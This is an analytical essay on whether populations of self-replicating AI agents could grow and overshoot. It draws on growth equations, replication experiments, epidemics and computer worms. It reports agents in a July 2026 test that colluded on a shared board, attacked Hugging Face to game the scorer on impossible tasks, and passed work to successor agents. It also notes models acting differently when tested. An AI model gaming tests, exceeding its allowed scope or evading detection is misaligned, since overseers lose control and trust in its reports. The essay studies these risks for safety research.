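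AI agents have no close counterpart to the immune system. According to Wu and colleagues, an agent that corrects itself doesn't gain lasting immunity and may take up the same plan again. Immunity greatly changes the course of an epidemic. A disease with an R0 of 3 that leaves people immune infects most of them and then fades. If nobody becomes immune, the disease settles at the point where each case causes exactly one more. Assuming everyone mixes evenly, a third of the population would then be susceptible and two thirds infected at any time.

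Defenders of software, however, have advantages that bodies lack. A company can send a fix to a million machines overnight. Wu and colleagues found that two supposedly separate test environments could exchange data through a shared network, and that disconnecting the receiver ended the exchange without interrupting its other work. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports experiments in which, among agents infected early enough to pass the infection on, 43% infected no others, while the top fifth accounted for 62% of the spread. Screening what the most widely read agents write could therefore prevent a large share of infections. Whether an AI population would meet few checks depends on how well people use these advantages, which can't be determined from the history of rabbits.

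Generation times are hard to compare between AI and organisms because an agent might start another in minutes, while developers take months to produce a new model. *Share-Borne AI Virus* measures the time between infections in steps of its simulation and warns against comparing the result with biological values. The argument depends on how fast agents multiply relative to how fast people respond. A population that doubled every hour would grow about a thousandfold in ten hours, so weekly inspections, though frequent enough for rabbits, would come far too late. This makes it more plausible that harm could arrive before anyone corrected it.

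Short generations also leave more time for selection, but claims about evolved virulence apply to AI agents only under several conditions. The agents must vary in harshness and pass that variation on, as virus strains do. They must also go through many generations before a shutdown or shortage ends the process, and the damage done by harsher agents must reduce their chances to spread. A computer worm that rewrote itself might meet all of these conditions, but a company's agents that start each morning from the same weights and instructions would not.

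Planning is the clearest difference. Neither a virus nor a rabbit can foresee a shortage or a cull, but an AI agent might foresee both. Chassang's model leaves this out, because his agents follow inherited principles mechanically and the prospect of punishment doesn't deter them. Real AI agents might hold back before resources ran short, or hide before defenders arrived. The reindeer's failure to stop is therefore weak evidence that AI agents would do the same, and the claim needs evidence from AI agents themselves.

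## Can a population of AI agents grow by itself?

AI agents run because people start them, whereas rabbits and viruses inherit the ability to multiply. The overshoot argument therefore needs evidence that agents could start other agents themselves and that their population could gain members faster than it loses them. Crawley and Tanaka offer a mathematical theory of how such growth might begin, but write that nobody has yet observed it. However, researchers have now had AI models install working copies of a model on other machines, and in July 2026 hundreds of agents joined a group that no human had planned.

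### Why a large group might grow while a small one shrinks

When agents work alone, growth depends only on how capable each one is. In Crawley and Tanaka's equation, the population grows if q, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is greater than μ/κ, the loss rate divided by the number of agents that each success adds. If each success adds two agents and a fifth of the population disappears each round, q must exceed 0.1. If q is only 0.05, ten agents add one and lose two, while a thousand agents add 100 and lose 200. Both groups shrink at the same rate, so the larger one just takes longer to die out.

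Crawley and Tanaka then let the agents collaborate. The whole group makes one joint attempt per round, which succeeds with a probability p(N) that rises with the number of agents, N. A success adds κ agents for every existing member. The equation becomes

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

and the group grows when p(N) is greater than μ/κ.

To work out how p(N) might rise, they treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Searching one level deeper solves a fixed fraction of the cases that have failed so far, but it also multiplies the number of paths to explore, so each level costs several times as much as the one before. A larger group can search deeper if its members explore different branches and share what they find. Together these assumptions give

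p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₁)N^(−β)

Here p₁ is the chance that a single agent succeeds. The exponent β, which Crawley and Tanaka call the collaboration gain, measures how much extra members help. Each doubling of the group multiplies its chance of failure by 2^(−β).

In an invented case, a lone agent succeeds 5% of the time and β is 0.02, so each doubling removes only about 1.4% of the remaining chance of failure. As before, κ is 2 and μ is 0.2.

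| Agents | Chance of success per round | Average number added per 100 agents | Lost per 100 agents | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 10.0 | 20 | −10.0 |
| 10 | 9.3% | 18.6 | 20 | −1.4 |
| 15 | 10.0% | 20.0 | 20 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 13.4% | 26.7 | 20 | +6.7 |
| 1,000 | 17.3% | 34.5 | 20 | +14.5 |
| 10,000 | 21.0% | 42.0 | 20 | +22.0 |

On average, groups of fewer than about 15 agents die out and larger ones grow, although each agent is as able as it was alone. This is a strong Allee effect, and it appears here even though collaboration helps very little.

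Small changes in the inputs change the threshold a lot. If β were 0.01, the threshold would be about 220 agents, the square of its earlier value. If β stayed at 0.02 but defenders removed two fifths of the population each round instead of one fifth, the threshold would rise to about 5,400. If a lone agent's chance of success then improved from 5% to 10%, the threshold would fall to about 360, so better models can undo much of the gain from better defences.

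Crawley and Tanaka use another example to warn that safety tests on small groups could mislead. A laboratory tests groups of up to 16 agents and finds that 16 agents working together succeed 10% of the time, but growth would require 20%. The laboratory might conclude that the model can't multiply, because the groups it tested would shrink. But with a β of 0.035, any group of more than about 463 agents would grow. OpenAI's published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents, far fewer than it ran on the Navier–Stokes problem.

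In nature, a strong Allee effect often protects a place from invasion, because newcomers tend to arrive in small numbers and die out before they reach the threshold for growth. A developer that launches 10,000 agents at once removes that protection.

### How far to trust the threshold

The formula almost always gives a threshold, because as long as κ is greater than μ and extra members help at all, a large enough group will succeed often enough to grow. The threshold matters only if a population could reach it. If β were 0.001 in the invented case, for example, the threshold would be more than 10²³ agents, which nobody could ever run.

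That depends on how well large groups work together. Crawley and Tanaka try several assumptions about this in their laboratory example, and all of them give the same result for 16 agents.

| Useful work done by the group | Groups that grow |
|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to its size | Above about 463 agents |
| Rises more slowly, as when members duplicate work | Above about 1,714 agents |
| Levels off because of a shared bottleneck | Above about 550 agents |
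| Rises and then falls because of congestion | Between about 761 and 2,610 agents |

With the chosen values, no group of any size would grow if β were below about 0.026 in the bottleneck version or 0.033 in the congestion version.

There is little evidence about the real value of β. OpenAI published success rates for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents running on its model GPT-5.6 Sol. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to the results on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can produce a working exploit for a known software flaw. β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning effort the agents used. In the laboratory example, the threshold would then be between about 90 and 1,800 agents, and growth would be impossible at the lowest value of β in the bottleneck and congestion versions. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, β was between 0.113 and 0.328.

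Each of these estimates is based on three group sizes, and neither test asked a group to add members, so Crawley and Tanaka treat the results only as a check that their formula is not obviously wrong. They also cite Zhan and colleagues, who found that success on software tasks kept rising with the logarithm of group size up to 1,024 agents. This makes it less likely that the benefits of collaboration always stop growing at a few dozen agents, though reproducing software is a different task from breaking into computers.

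The equation also describes the average group, and a typical group may do much worse. In the collaborative version, the whole group makes a single attempt, so good and bad luck don't cancel out within a round. In the invented case, a group of 15 fails nine times in ten and loses a fifth of its members each time. When it succeeds, it grows to 2.8 times its size. If p stayed at 10%, ten rounds with one success would leave the group at 0.8⁹ × 2.8, or about 38% of its original size. The average stays steady only because a few lucky groups grow very large. A typical group would need about 1,400 members to avoid shrinking.

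A group below the threshold can also grow by luck. A group of ten, for example, has a 9% chance of jumping to 28 members in its first round. Keeping every group below 15 would therefore not guarantee safety, and a group of 20 would still probably die out. If a large group split into many teams that made separate attempts, its overall result would be closer to the average, but each team would have a lower chance of success because it is smaller.

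### When machines run short

Crawley and Tanaka assume that nothing runs short, so κ stays constant and a population above the threshold keeps growing. Their model can therefore describe a take-off but not an overshoot.

A simulator from Palisade Research, the safety group that published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, estimates how fast such agents could multiply. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, it uses success rates and copying times from Palisade's experiments and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. In one run, Anthropic's model Opus produced 13,000 replicas in twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. At that rate there would be 169 million replicas after a day and more than two trillion after a day and a half, far more than the number of computers in the world. Palisade calls the simulation an upper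 limit.

Crawley and Tanaka note that κ should depend on N if resources become scarce. The simplest way to do this in the invented case is to suppose that 10,000 machines are within reach and that κ falls in proportion to the share already occupied:

κ(N) = 2(1 − N/10,000)

The lower threshold stays at about 15 agents, because the shortage barely affects such a small group. But the population now stops growing just below 5,000, where additions again equal losses. An agent's machine becomes available again as soon as the agent disappears, so the population has no stock to use up, and if it grows slowly, it settles at its limit without overshooting.

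Overshoot becomes possible if agents use machines up. Suppose owners repair each machine when they remove an agent, so no agent can use it again. The group then grows only if 2p(N), multiplied by the share of machines that agents haven't yet taken, is greater than 0.2. When p(N) is 0.2, the group starts to shrink once agents have taken half the machines. Collaboration sped up the group's growth by raising its chance of success, but that chance falls as the group shrinks, which speeds up the decline. Newly discovered flaws would make some machines vulnerable again, but perhaps only enough to support a population much smaller than the peak. Electricity and the supply of chips would also limit κ, though people could add more of both.

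Defenders might stop growth long before machines ran short. Crawley and Tanaka assume that each agent faces the same risk of removal at any population size, but a large group may attract more attention. If the loss rate in the invented case doubled to 40 agents per 100 once the population passed 1,000, it would exceed the 34.5 per 100 that a group of that size adds, and the population would keep falling back to about 1,000. Agents that hid well would face a smaller increase in losses, and a rapidly growing group could get far past 1,000 before anyone responded.

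### Tests of self-replication

These equations can't show whether agents have the skills to get started. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured the rise from 5% to 60% on 11 of the 20 tasks in RepliBench, which tests the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the strongest models of 2025 did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to set up a copy and keep it running. UK AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

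RepliBench tests the skills separately. As UK AISI explains, a model that fails at them probably can't replicate, but a model that passes may still be unable to put them together. If an attempt had four independent stages and an agent succeeded at each 60% of the time, the whole attempt would work 13% of the time. That is still above the 10% success rate a lone agent needs in the invented case. A population can grow even if nearly every attempt fails, as long as a failure sets the agent back very little and a success adds several new members.

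Palisade tested the whole sequence in 2026, on machines with deliberately weak defences. Within a year, the success rate rose from 6% with Anthropic's Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6, and from 0% with OpenAI's GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself across four machines on three continents without human help after its first instruction. Each copy made the next, which is closer to what the growth equation describes than a single successful copy would be.

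The 81% refers to Opus installing the weights of Qwen, a weaker model, rather than copying itself. The Decoder explains that Opus and GPT have no access to their own weights, so the experimenters had them install Qwen's instead. From the second generation onward, the growth of such a population would depend on Qwen's success rate. The simulated run with 13,000 replicas would therefore overstate that growth unless Qwen were as good at spreading as Opus.

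In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who had no part in the experiments, compares the test environments to "soft jelly" and says the outcome might be far less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring. He adds that copying 100 gigabytes to every new machine would be very noticeable. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade, thinks we will soon reach the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI that had copied itself to thousands of computers. O'Reilly's objections are good reasons to expect a low success rate and a high loss rate at present, but they are weaker as a forecast because models are becoming smaller and more capable.

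In an Anthropic study from October 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the separate steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in simplified tests. These tests left out some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to complete the whole process in these tests too by the end of the year.

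Such models could run on cheap household devices instead of expensive data-centre chips. In one evaluation, a model with 9 billion parameters ran on eight of nine types of hardware. Zhou and Freeman think a population spread across such devices would be hard to shut down, because nobody controls them all from one place, but they expect it to grow slowly, doubling over a period of days. If it doubled every three days and lost no members, one infected device would become a million in two months. At the speed of Palisade's simulation, the same growth would take less than 18 hours. Slower growth would give people far more time to respond, but they might have to reach many owners who didn't know their devices were infected.

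*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews older evidence and rates autonomous replication "speculative". It weighs two 2025 studies, one by Pan and colleagues that gave weak evidence that AI systems could replicate, and one by the RepliBench team that gave weak evidence that they could not. The 2026 experiments have since gone further, because models completed the whole sequence and their copies repeated it. But the review's main reservation still applies, since no one has shown an AI system obtaining its own resources, avoiding detection and continuing to expand in realistic conditions without human help.

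The experiments measure the success rate in the growth equation under easy conditions. They provide almost no evidence about μ, because nobody was trying to remove the copies, and little about κ outside the laboratory, because the experimenters supplied the targets. Even a perfect success rate would not produce growth if κ were smaller than μ. But the results make it much harder to argue that agents lack the basic ability, so the case against self-sustaining growth now depends more on defences, the number of suitable machines, and whether agents would try.

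### Recruits are not offspring

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence that agents will form a large group without permission. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied it for METR, which tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

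On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, intending to keep them isolated from one another. Faults in the test made some of their tasks impossible. While looking for ways to cheat, many agents found traces of others in a system they all used, and one set up the main message board. More than 50 agents were using it within a few hours, and roughly 1,200 had taken part by 13 July. Wijk and colleagues think the 700 or so agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could get a passing score on tasks they couldn't solve.

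This was growth by Crawley and Tanaka's definition, which counts recruits as additions. But OpenAI had launched all of these agents. The group grew partly because OpenAI started further batches on 10 and 11 July, which gave the group more agents to recruit. Activity fell after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. A graph of the group's membership would look like a population growing rapidly, even though no agent had launched another.

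Recruitment can't produce more members than there are agents to recruit. Even at 1,200 members, the group included at most about 6% of the agents that OpenAI had launched. OpenAI could also have cut off the supply of recruits by not launching any more agents. If agents could start new agents on stolen machines, neither limit would hold, because the group could create its own members.

That difference matters most for overshoot. The July group caused harm, but recruitment alone could not have made it outgrow its environment. The incident is therefore direct evidence of collective misbehaviour, but only indirect evidence for the first premise of the overshoot argument.

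It does support the claim that collaboration makes agents more capable. Wijk and colleagues report that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone, often because some agents ran experiments that might have made them fail their own tasks. But the benefits did not grow in proportion to the group's size. The agent that did most to coordinate the work complained of "too many duplicate efforts", which fits Crawley and Tanaka's higher-threshold version better than their basic one.

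The group's knowledge could also outlast the agent that gathered it. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that when the agent that set up the board was running low on its computing budget, it gave its accumulated work to a new agent with more resources. The new agent then assigned jobs across the group. No agent had copied itself, but if a later group learned to start new agents, each generation could begin with the experience of the last.

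Recruitment could also make reproduction more likely to succeed. In the invented case, a lone agent that tried to multiply would probably fail, because it would be well below the threshold of 15. If it first recruited 200 agents launched by others, it would have a much better chance. Recruitment is fast and needs no stolen machines, so it could help a group pass a threshold that it would rarely reach through reproduction alone. Nothing in the reports suggests that the July agents were trying to do this, and nobody knows what their threshold would have been.

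### What to measure

Geist and colleagues offer their three ecological indicators as illustrations of a method, and they also discuss its limits. Such an indicator could give early warning, because population models relate current measurements, such as rates of growth and loss, to what may happen later. But it is only as reliable as the model behind it, and it is hard to tell from early growth alone whether a population will level off or crash. Outsiders would also have trouble applying such an indicator to AI, because only developers and cloud companies have the necessary figures on running agents.

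Crawley and Tanaka want laboratories to test increasingly large groups of agents in controlled conditions. They call this ecological red teaming (red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Testers would measure how the chance of acquiring new machines or copying weights changes with the number of agents. They would also estimate how many agents the new machines could support and how quickly defenders would shut them down. Under a related policy, population pacing, a developer would add agents only gradually and keep the number deployed below the estimated threshold. It would repeat the estimate for each new generation of models, because more capable agents need fewer partners.

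Such tests could detect a danger that tests of single agents would miss. They would work best if the threshold were low. If it were 500 agents, testers could work up to 100 or 200, see the success rate rising and stop in time. If groups hit congestion or a bottleneck only at 2,000, tests at 200 would not reveal it, and the developer might be needlessly cautious. It would be worse if the developer were not cautious enough. A group of 2,000 might discover a way of organising itself that no smaller group had used, and a smooth curve through the earlier results would not predict it.

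Laboratory tests are also poor at measuring losses. Testers choose how fast a simulated defender removes agents, but outside the laboratory the rate depends on thousands of companies and on people who may never check their devices. UK AISI also found that in a few cases models detected that they were being tested and behaved differently. If agents held back in a test, the threshold would look higher than it was.

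The tests carry some of the risk themselves, as the July attack showed. A test of whether 1,000 agents could escape would need much better containment, and if that failed, the testers would have released the kind of group they were worried about. Population pacing also has a gap, because it applies to each developer separately. If the threshold were 463 and two developers each ran 300 agents, both would be within the limit, but the two groups together would exceed it if they found a way to cooperate.

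Rana and Singh ask about inheritance instead of group size. Their five-part assessment covers copying, memory, variation, selection and access to tools. They consider it urgent because some agents already rewrite their own instructions, skills and memories during a single continuous run. Ordinary safety checks focus on what a model can do and how people intend to use it, so they could miss the point at which a product becomes a population of agents that change and persist.

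Assessors who applied these questions to the July agents would have found most of the warning signs. The agents had tools and a way to preserve what they learned, they kept changing their methods, and they believed a scorer would reward some results and reject others. They did not create new instances, so an assessor who required all five properties would have passed them. An assessor who examined only one agent might also have passed it, because the memory that mattered was on a board shared by hundreds. The assessment would be more useful if it covered everything that agents could read and write together, but it still would not give the number of agents at which growth might begin.

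Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but most of the ones they list are rules for release. They say that agents should not obtain cloud computers on their own or deploy themselves without supervision, and that developers should run them in closed environments, keep independent records of risky actions and test in advance that they can be shut down. These rules contain no numbers, but they would affect the growth equation. A ban on obtaining cloud computers would lower κ, and letting developers revoke versions would raise μ. The rules would do little about a model that anyone can download, because a person who wanted it to spread could run it without the restrictions, and the small models that concern Zhou and Freeman need no cloud account.

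## How often do invaders, diseases and computer worms destroy their hosts?

Even if a population of AI agents could grow by itself, it might not do lasting damage. A common argument is that parasites and invaders rarely destroy what they live on, because any that did would die too. The evidence mostly supports this for newcomers that depend on a single victim, but much less for those that can live on something else. The overshoot argument also predicts that the newcomers' own population will crash, but the evidence for this is poor.

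### Most introduced species do little harm

*Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species* (Roy, Pauchard and colleagues, 2023) reviews the research for IPBES, an intergovernmental body on biodiversity. It counts more than 37,000 species that have become established in regions where people introduced them. Studies document harm from more than 3,500 of these, or nearly one in ten. The harmful share ranges from 6% of introduced plants to 22% of introduced invertebrates.

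Invasive species contributed to 60% of the recorded extinctions of animals and plants worldwide and were the only known cause of 16%, but a few newcomers do most of the damage. Roy and colleagues attribute 1,215 local extinctions, in which a species disappears from one area, to at least 218 invasive species, or about 0.6% of the established newcomers. If all we know about a species is that it has established itself somewhere new, we should not expect it to wipe anything out.

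Islands account for 90% of the global extinctions in which invaders were a major cause. The harm also depends on the place in ways that biologists can't yet predict. The sea walnut, a kind of comb jelly, ate so much of the Black Sea's plankton that it contributed to the collapse of the anchovy there, but it has not had this effect in the Mediterranean, the Baltic or the North Sea.

Invaders most often harm native species by changing soil, water or other features of the environment (27% of documented cases) or by competing with them (24%). Predation accounts for 18% and plant-eating for 12%, so most of the documented harm doesn't come from eating the victim. An invader that ruins another species' habitat loses nothing when that species disappears, which means the reassurance about parasites doesn't apply to it.

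Microbes cause few of the known local extinctions. According to IPBES's *Invasive alien species data on trends and impacts*, vertebrates make up 50.9% of the invaders responsible and microbes 1.2%. If those shares apply to the 218 species known to have caused local extinctions, about a quarter of all invasive vertebrates have caused one, compared with about 2% of invasive microbes. Some of this gap may exist because extinctions are easier to trace to vertebrates than to microbes.

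Biologists long relied on the "tens rule", which holds that about 10% of introduced species establish themselves and about 10% of those do serious harm. *Tens rule* (Jeschke and Pyšek, 2018) combined 102 tests of the rule and found no support for it. On average, about 25% of plants and invertebrates and 50% of vertebrates succeeded at each step of an invasion, such as establishing themselves or spreading. At those rates, about 6% of plants and invertebrates and 25% of vertebrates would complete two steps, compared with 1% under the rule. *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024), from the US climate research centre NE CASC, adds that the rule was based on small samples from a few parts of Britain and Australia.

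The newer figures may be too high because failed introductions leave few records. Suppose people release 1,000 species and 100 establish themselves. If naturalists record every success but only one failure in five, they will count 100 successes among 280 introductions, a rate of 36% when the true rate is 10%. The IPBES total of 37,000 leaves out failures. But Roy and colleagues think the number of harmful species is probably an underestimate, and some species begin to spread only long after they arrive.

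Records of AI incidents probably have the same bias. If an agent copied itself once and the copy crashed, people might not notice. The attack on Hugging Face became public because it succeeded. A list of known incidents would therefore make AI agents look better at spreading than they are.

### How often invaders boom and collapse

The idea that newcomers multiply because they are poorly adapted is old. *Stochastic colonization, transient and boom–bust dynamics shape invasions by native taxa* quotes the ecologist Charles Elton, who wrote almost a century ago that many of the most striking increases in animal numbers occur when a species enters a country where it "does not at first fit harmoniously".

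Nobody knows how often such a boom ends in collapse. Strayer, D'Antonio and colleagues (2017) reviewed 56 papers on the subject in *Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions* but gave no overall rate. Earlier authors disagreed about how common the pattern is. One book called it "not common" and a detailed study called spontaneous crashes a minor phenomenon, while two textbooks described the pattern as common or possibly common. A 2016 study of introduced birds found many populations that had fallen by at least 90% within ten years of their peak.

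Some of these collapses may not be real. Researchers often measure a collapse by comparing the highest count with the lowest one after it, which can make ordinary ups and downs look like a crash. A population that varied between 700 and 1,300 around a steady average of 1,000 would seem to have fallen by 46% if the high count came first. When Strayer and colleagues tested this method on simulated populations, it badly exaggerated how common and severe collapses were. A fifth of the studies they reviewed covered five years or less, which is often too short to tell a lasting collapse from a temporary dip.

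The cause of collapses matters as much as how often they happen, but only 29% of the papers demonstrated a cause. Many collapses have nothing to do with overshoot. Predators or diseases may eventually attack the newcomer, people may cull it, or a later invader may replace it. In much of North America's Great Lakes, quagga mussels replaced zebra mussels, became even more numerous and had a greater effect on the lakes. The zebra mussels' collapse did not help the native species there.

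Strayer and colleagues also describe collapses that are closer to overshoot. Some earthworms that invade North American forests seem to boom while they eat built-up leaf litter, then decline as it runs out. Smooth cordgrass in the Yangtze estuary spread for five years, then began to decline because it had trapped so much sediment that the tide covered it for less and less time. The researchers suspect that such collapses are most likely on islands and in lakes, where resources run out sooner and animals can't leave. The reindeer of St Matthew Island fit that pattern.

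Other booms last for decades. *Dynamics of Marenzelleria spp. Biomass and Environmental Variability* describes a small crustacean that has stayed abundant in the eastern Gulf of Finland since the late 1990s. A population can also fall and recover. Lionfish numbers in the northern Gulf of Mexico dropped sharply after a skin disease appeared, but *Precipitous Declines in Northern Gulf of Mexico Invasive Lionfish Populations* reports possible signs of a rebound by late 2018.

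A steep rise in deaths doesn't always reduce an invader's numbers. Over the first 20 years of zebra mussels' invasion of the Hudson River, their yearly death rate rose from 46% to more than 99%, partly because native crabs ate more of them. The population stayed about the same size because enough young mussels survived to replace the dead. Similarly, people could remove AI agents much faster without reducing their number if the remaining agents had enough unused machines to copy themselves to.

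### Why a parasite usually dies out first

The reassurance about parasites is based on the fact that, for many diseases, each case infects fewer others as hosts become scarce. Suppose a deadly disease has an R0 of 5 in a population of 10,000. Once fewer than 2,000 healthy hosts remain, each case leads to less than one new case on average, and the outbreak begins to fade. De Castro and Bolker (2005), in *Mechanisms of disease‐induced extinction*, note that the simplest models of a parasite with a single host therefore predict that the parasite will always die out before its host.

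But the outbreak doesn't stop at 2,000, because hosts that are already sick go on infecting others. If the disease killed everyone it infected and no young were born in the meantime, the standard epidemic equations predict about 70 survivors out of 10,000. In an equally crowded population of 100, they predict fewer than one on average. Small populations are therefore at much greater risk of being wiped out, even when the disease spreads no faster.

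De Castro and Bolker found that field studies of disease and extinction most often cite small host populations and reservoirs as causes. A reservoir is another species, or another stage of life, that carries the infection without dying from it. Because the reservoir keeps producing new infections, the disease doesn't fade when vulnerable hosts become scarce. A germ that can survive outside its host can also persist when hosts are scarce.

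Becoming rare also doesn't protect a species if each host keeps meeting the same number of others, as with many sexually transmitted diseases. Boldin and Kisdi (2016) note that an epidemic can then drive its host extinct. Biologists feared this would happen to the Tasmanian devil, which suffers from a contagious facial cancer. Devils spread it by biting each other, especially when they mate, and they seek out mates even when few devils remain.

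Biologists know of few species that disease has destroyed. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* (2006), a paper on Tasmanian devils, reported that no pathogen with a single host was known to have driven that host extinct. Heard, Smith and colleagues (2013), in *Increased threat of disease as species move towards extinction*, describe disease as a common cause of local declines but an infrequent cause of extinction worldwide. McCallum (2012), in *Disease and the dynamics of extinction*, agrees that few extinctions are clearly due to disease, but warns that firm evidence is extremely hard to gather afterwards. Because researchers have to infer how a species died out after it has gone, as *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* explains, the true number could be considerably higher.

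### The chytrid fungus

The most destructive wildlife disease on record, caused by a chytrid fungus that attacks the skin of frogs and other amphibians, meets several of these conditions at once. According to *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*, the fungus often spreads through water, so a frog can catch it without meeting another frog. Tadpoles and more tolerant species carry it and survive, so it can persist while a vulnerable species dies out.

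In 2019 Scheele and colleagues estimated that the fungus had contributed to declines in at least 501 amphibian species, 90 of which were extinct or presumed to be. In 2020 Lambert and colleagues objected that the data and methods behind the figure of 501 were deficient, and that nobody yet knew how many species the disease had affected. Scheele and colleagues stood by their figure, replying that the critics had considered too narrow a range of evidence. The total is uncertain, but both sides accept that the disease is a serious threat to amphibians.

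Whether hosts survive also depends on whether they adapt. In the model in *Drivers of the likelihood of evolutionary rescue*, extinction was generally more likely when hosts did not evolve and when a reservoir kept reinfecting them, and least likely when hosts could recover with immunity. Unlike frogs, people don't have to wait for useful mutations, but they would still need enough time to adapt between the first infections and the worst damage.

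### Newcomers that can live on something else

Predators have a similar limit, since a predator that eats nearly all its prey usually starves before it catches the last of them. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt concludes in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* that predators usually cause extinctions only if their prey has not adapted to them and the predators also eat other species, so their numbers don't fall when one kind of prey runs out.

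People were the most destructive example. About 34% of mammal species died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago. Following a review, Steinhardt attributes much of this loss to people, with climate change contributing. His longer document, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, gives the loss of large mammal species as about two thirds in Australasia and North America, but only 5% in Africa south of the Sahara, where mammals had evolved alongside people. People hunted some animals to extinction and then lived on others, without their own population crashing. This is closer to the second view's well-adapted AI than to the first view's agents that ruin themselves.

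AI agents would probably not depend on a small number of victims, because there are billions of people and billions of computers. But a single flaw might exist on only a few thousand machines, and agents that could use only that flaw would be like a disease in a small herd.

Agents would meet the other conditions more easily. Unmaintained machines could act as a reservoir from which agents returned to repaired networks whenever a new flaw appeared. A stored model file could survive for years without being run, much as some germs survive in soil or water. If agents searched for machines at random, they would spread more slowly as fewer vulnerable ones remained. Scarcity would slow them much less if they found targets through stolen contact lists and passwords, which would make them more like the Tasmanian devil's cancer.

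A parasite that kills its hosts runs short of them, and the shortage limits its spread. AI agents can harm people without losing the machines they run on, so this limit would come late or not at all, even if the agents needed people to keep the power on.

### Four computer worms

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. Worms are the closest digital examples of fast growth without adaptation, because their programmers could not test them on the whole internet before releasing them. The table compares four of the best-known worms. The counts are estimates, and those for the Morris worm and Conficker are especially rough.

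| Worm | Released | Machines reached | Time to reach most of them | Effect | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris | November 1988 | About 6,000 | Less than a day | Slowed or stopped machines with extra copies | Administrators shared fixes within days |
| Slammer | January 2003 | At least 75,000 | About 10 minutes | Flooded networks but left files alone | Operators blocked it, and owners restarted and repaired machines |
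| Witty | March 2004 | About 12,000 | About 45 minutes | Gradually overwrote disks | Machines failed, or people disconnected them |
| Conficker | November 2008 | Millions | Months | Kept machines running but blocked security updates | Dwindled over many years |

Robert Tappan Morris, a student at Cornell University, seems to have wanted his worm to spread quietly. It checked whether a machine already had a copy, and if so, the extra copy would usually quit. But Morris worried that administrators would fake a copy to keep the worm out, so he made it ignore the check one time in seven. The worm spread so fast that one in seven was far too often. A machine reached 70 times could end up with about ten extra copies, and many machines became too slow to use.

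The Morris worm got into computers easily but was poorly adapted to persisting in them. Its author did not design it to destroy anything and failed to foresee the damage it would cause. That damage drew attention, and people soon removed the worm.

The Slammer worm fit in a single packet of data, which each infected machine sent to random internet addresses as fast as it could. Roughly 75,000 of the 4.3 billion or so possible addresses belonged to vulnerable machines, so about one packet in 57,000 would reach one. At an average of 4,000 packets a second, each infected machine would at first reach a vulnerable one about every 14 seconds, and the number of infections would double about every ten seconds. The observed doubling time was 8.5 seconds.

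Within about three minutes, the worm's copies were sending so many packets that they crowded out each other's traffic, which slowed their spread. This wasn't overshoot, because bandwidth, like computing time, isn't a stock that runs out. People removed the worm by blocking its packets and restarting machines. By then it had put cash machines out of service, disrupted flights and affected an emergency call centre near Seattle. Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw it exploited six months before the outbreak.

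Witty is the only one of the four that destroyed what it ran on. It attacked security software made by a single company. After every 20,000 packets it sent, it overwrote a small, randomly chosen part of the machine's disk. With about 12,000 vulnerable machines on the internet, about one packet in 358,000 would hit one. The worm would therefore damage an infected machine's disk about 18 times, on average, before it infected another machine. Those 18 writes covered little more than a megabyte, a tiny part of the disk, so most machines kept running long enough to pass the worm on.

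The Witty worm reached most of its possible hosts within an hour, even though it was slowly disabling them. About half of the infected machines had stopped transmitting it within 12 hours, partly because their disks were damaged and partly because people took them offline. Harm to the host limits a parasite only if it comes soon enough to reduce the parasite's spread, and for Witty it came too late. The worm could not have lasted, but it damaged 12,000 machines.

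Conficker was the gentlest on its hosts. It closed the flaw it had used to get in, which kept other worms out, and it blocked updates that might have removed it. It looked for instructions at hundreds of new web addresses every day, and a later version chose from 50,000. A group of companies and researchers cut it off from its operators by registering or blocking those addresses, but years later the worm was still on hundreds of thousands of machines.

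The four worms seem to show that a gentler worm lasts longer, as the theory of virulence would predict, but programmers chose these traits, and none of the worms evolved in response to its own success. Slammer was not gentle, yet it survived for years on machines that nobody had repaired. The four are also famous cases, and many other worms failed before anyone named them.

The worms are good evidence that self-copying software can do damage before people stop it, even when its methods are crude and a fix already exists. They are much weaker evidence that such software will destroy its environment. Most of the internet kept working through all four outbreaks, which ended far more because of defenders than because the worms ran out of computers to infect. This fits Boudry's expectation of a long arms race. AI-driven worms could be harder to stop, because they might find new flaws when people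 fixed the old ones.

### How often catastrophes have happened

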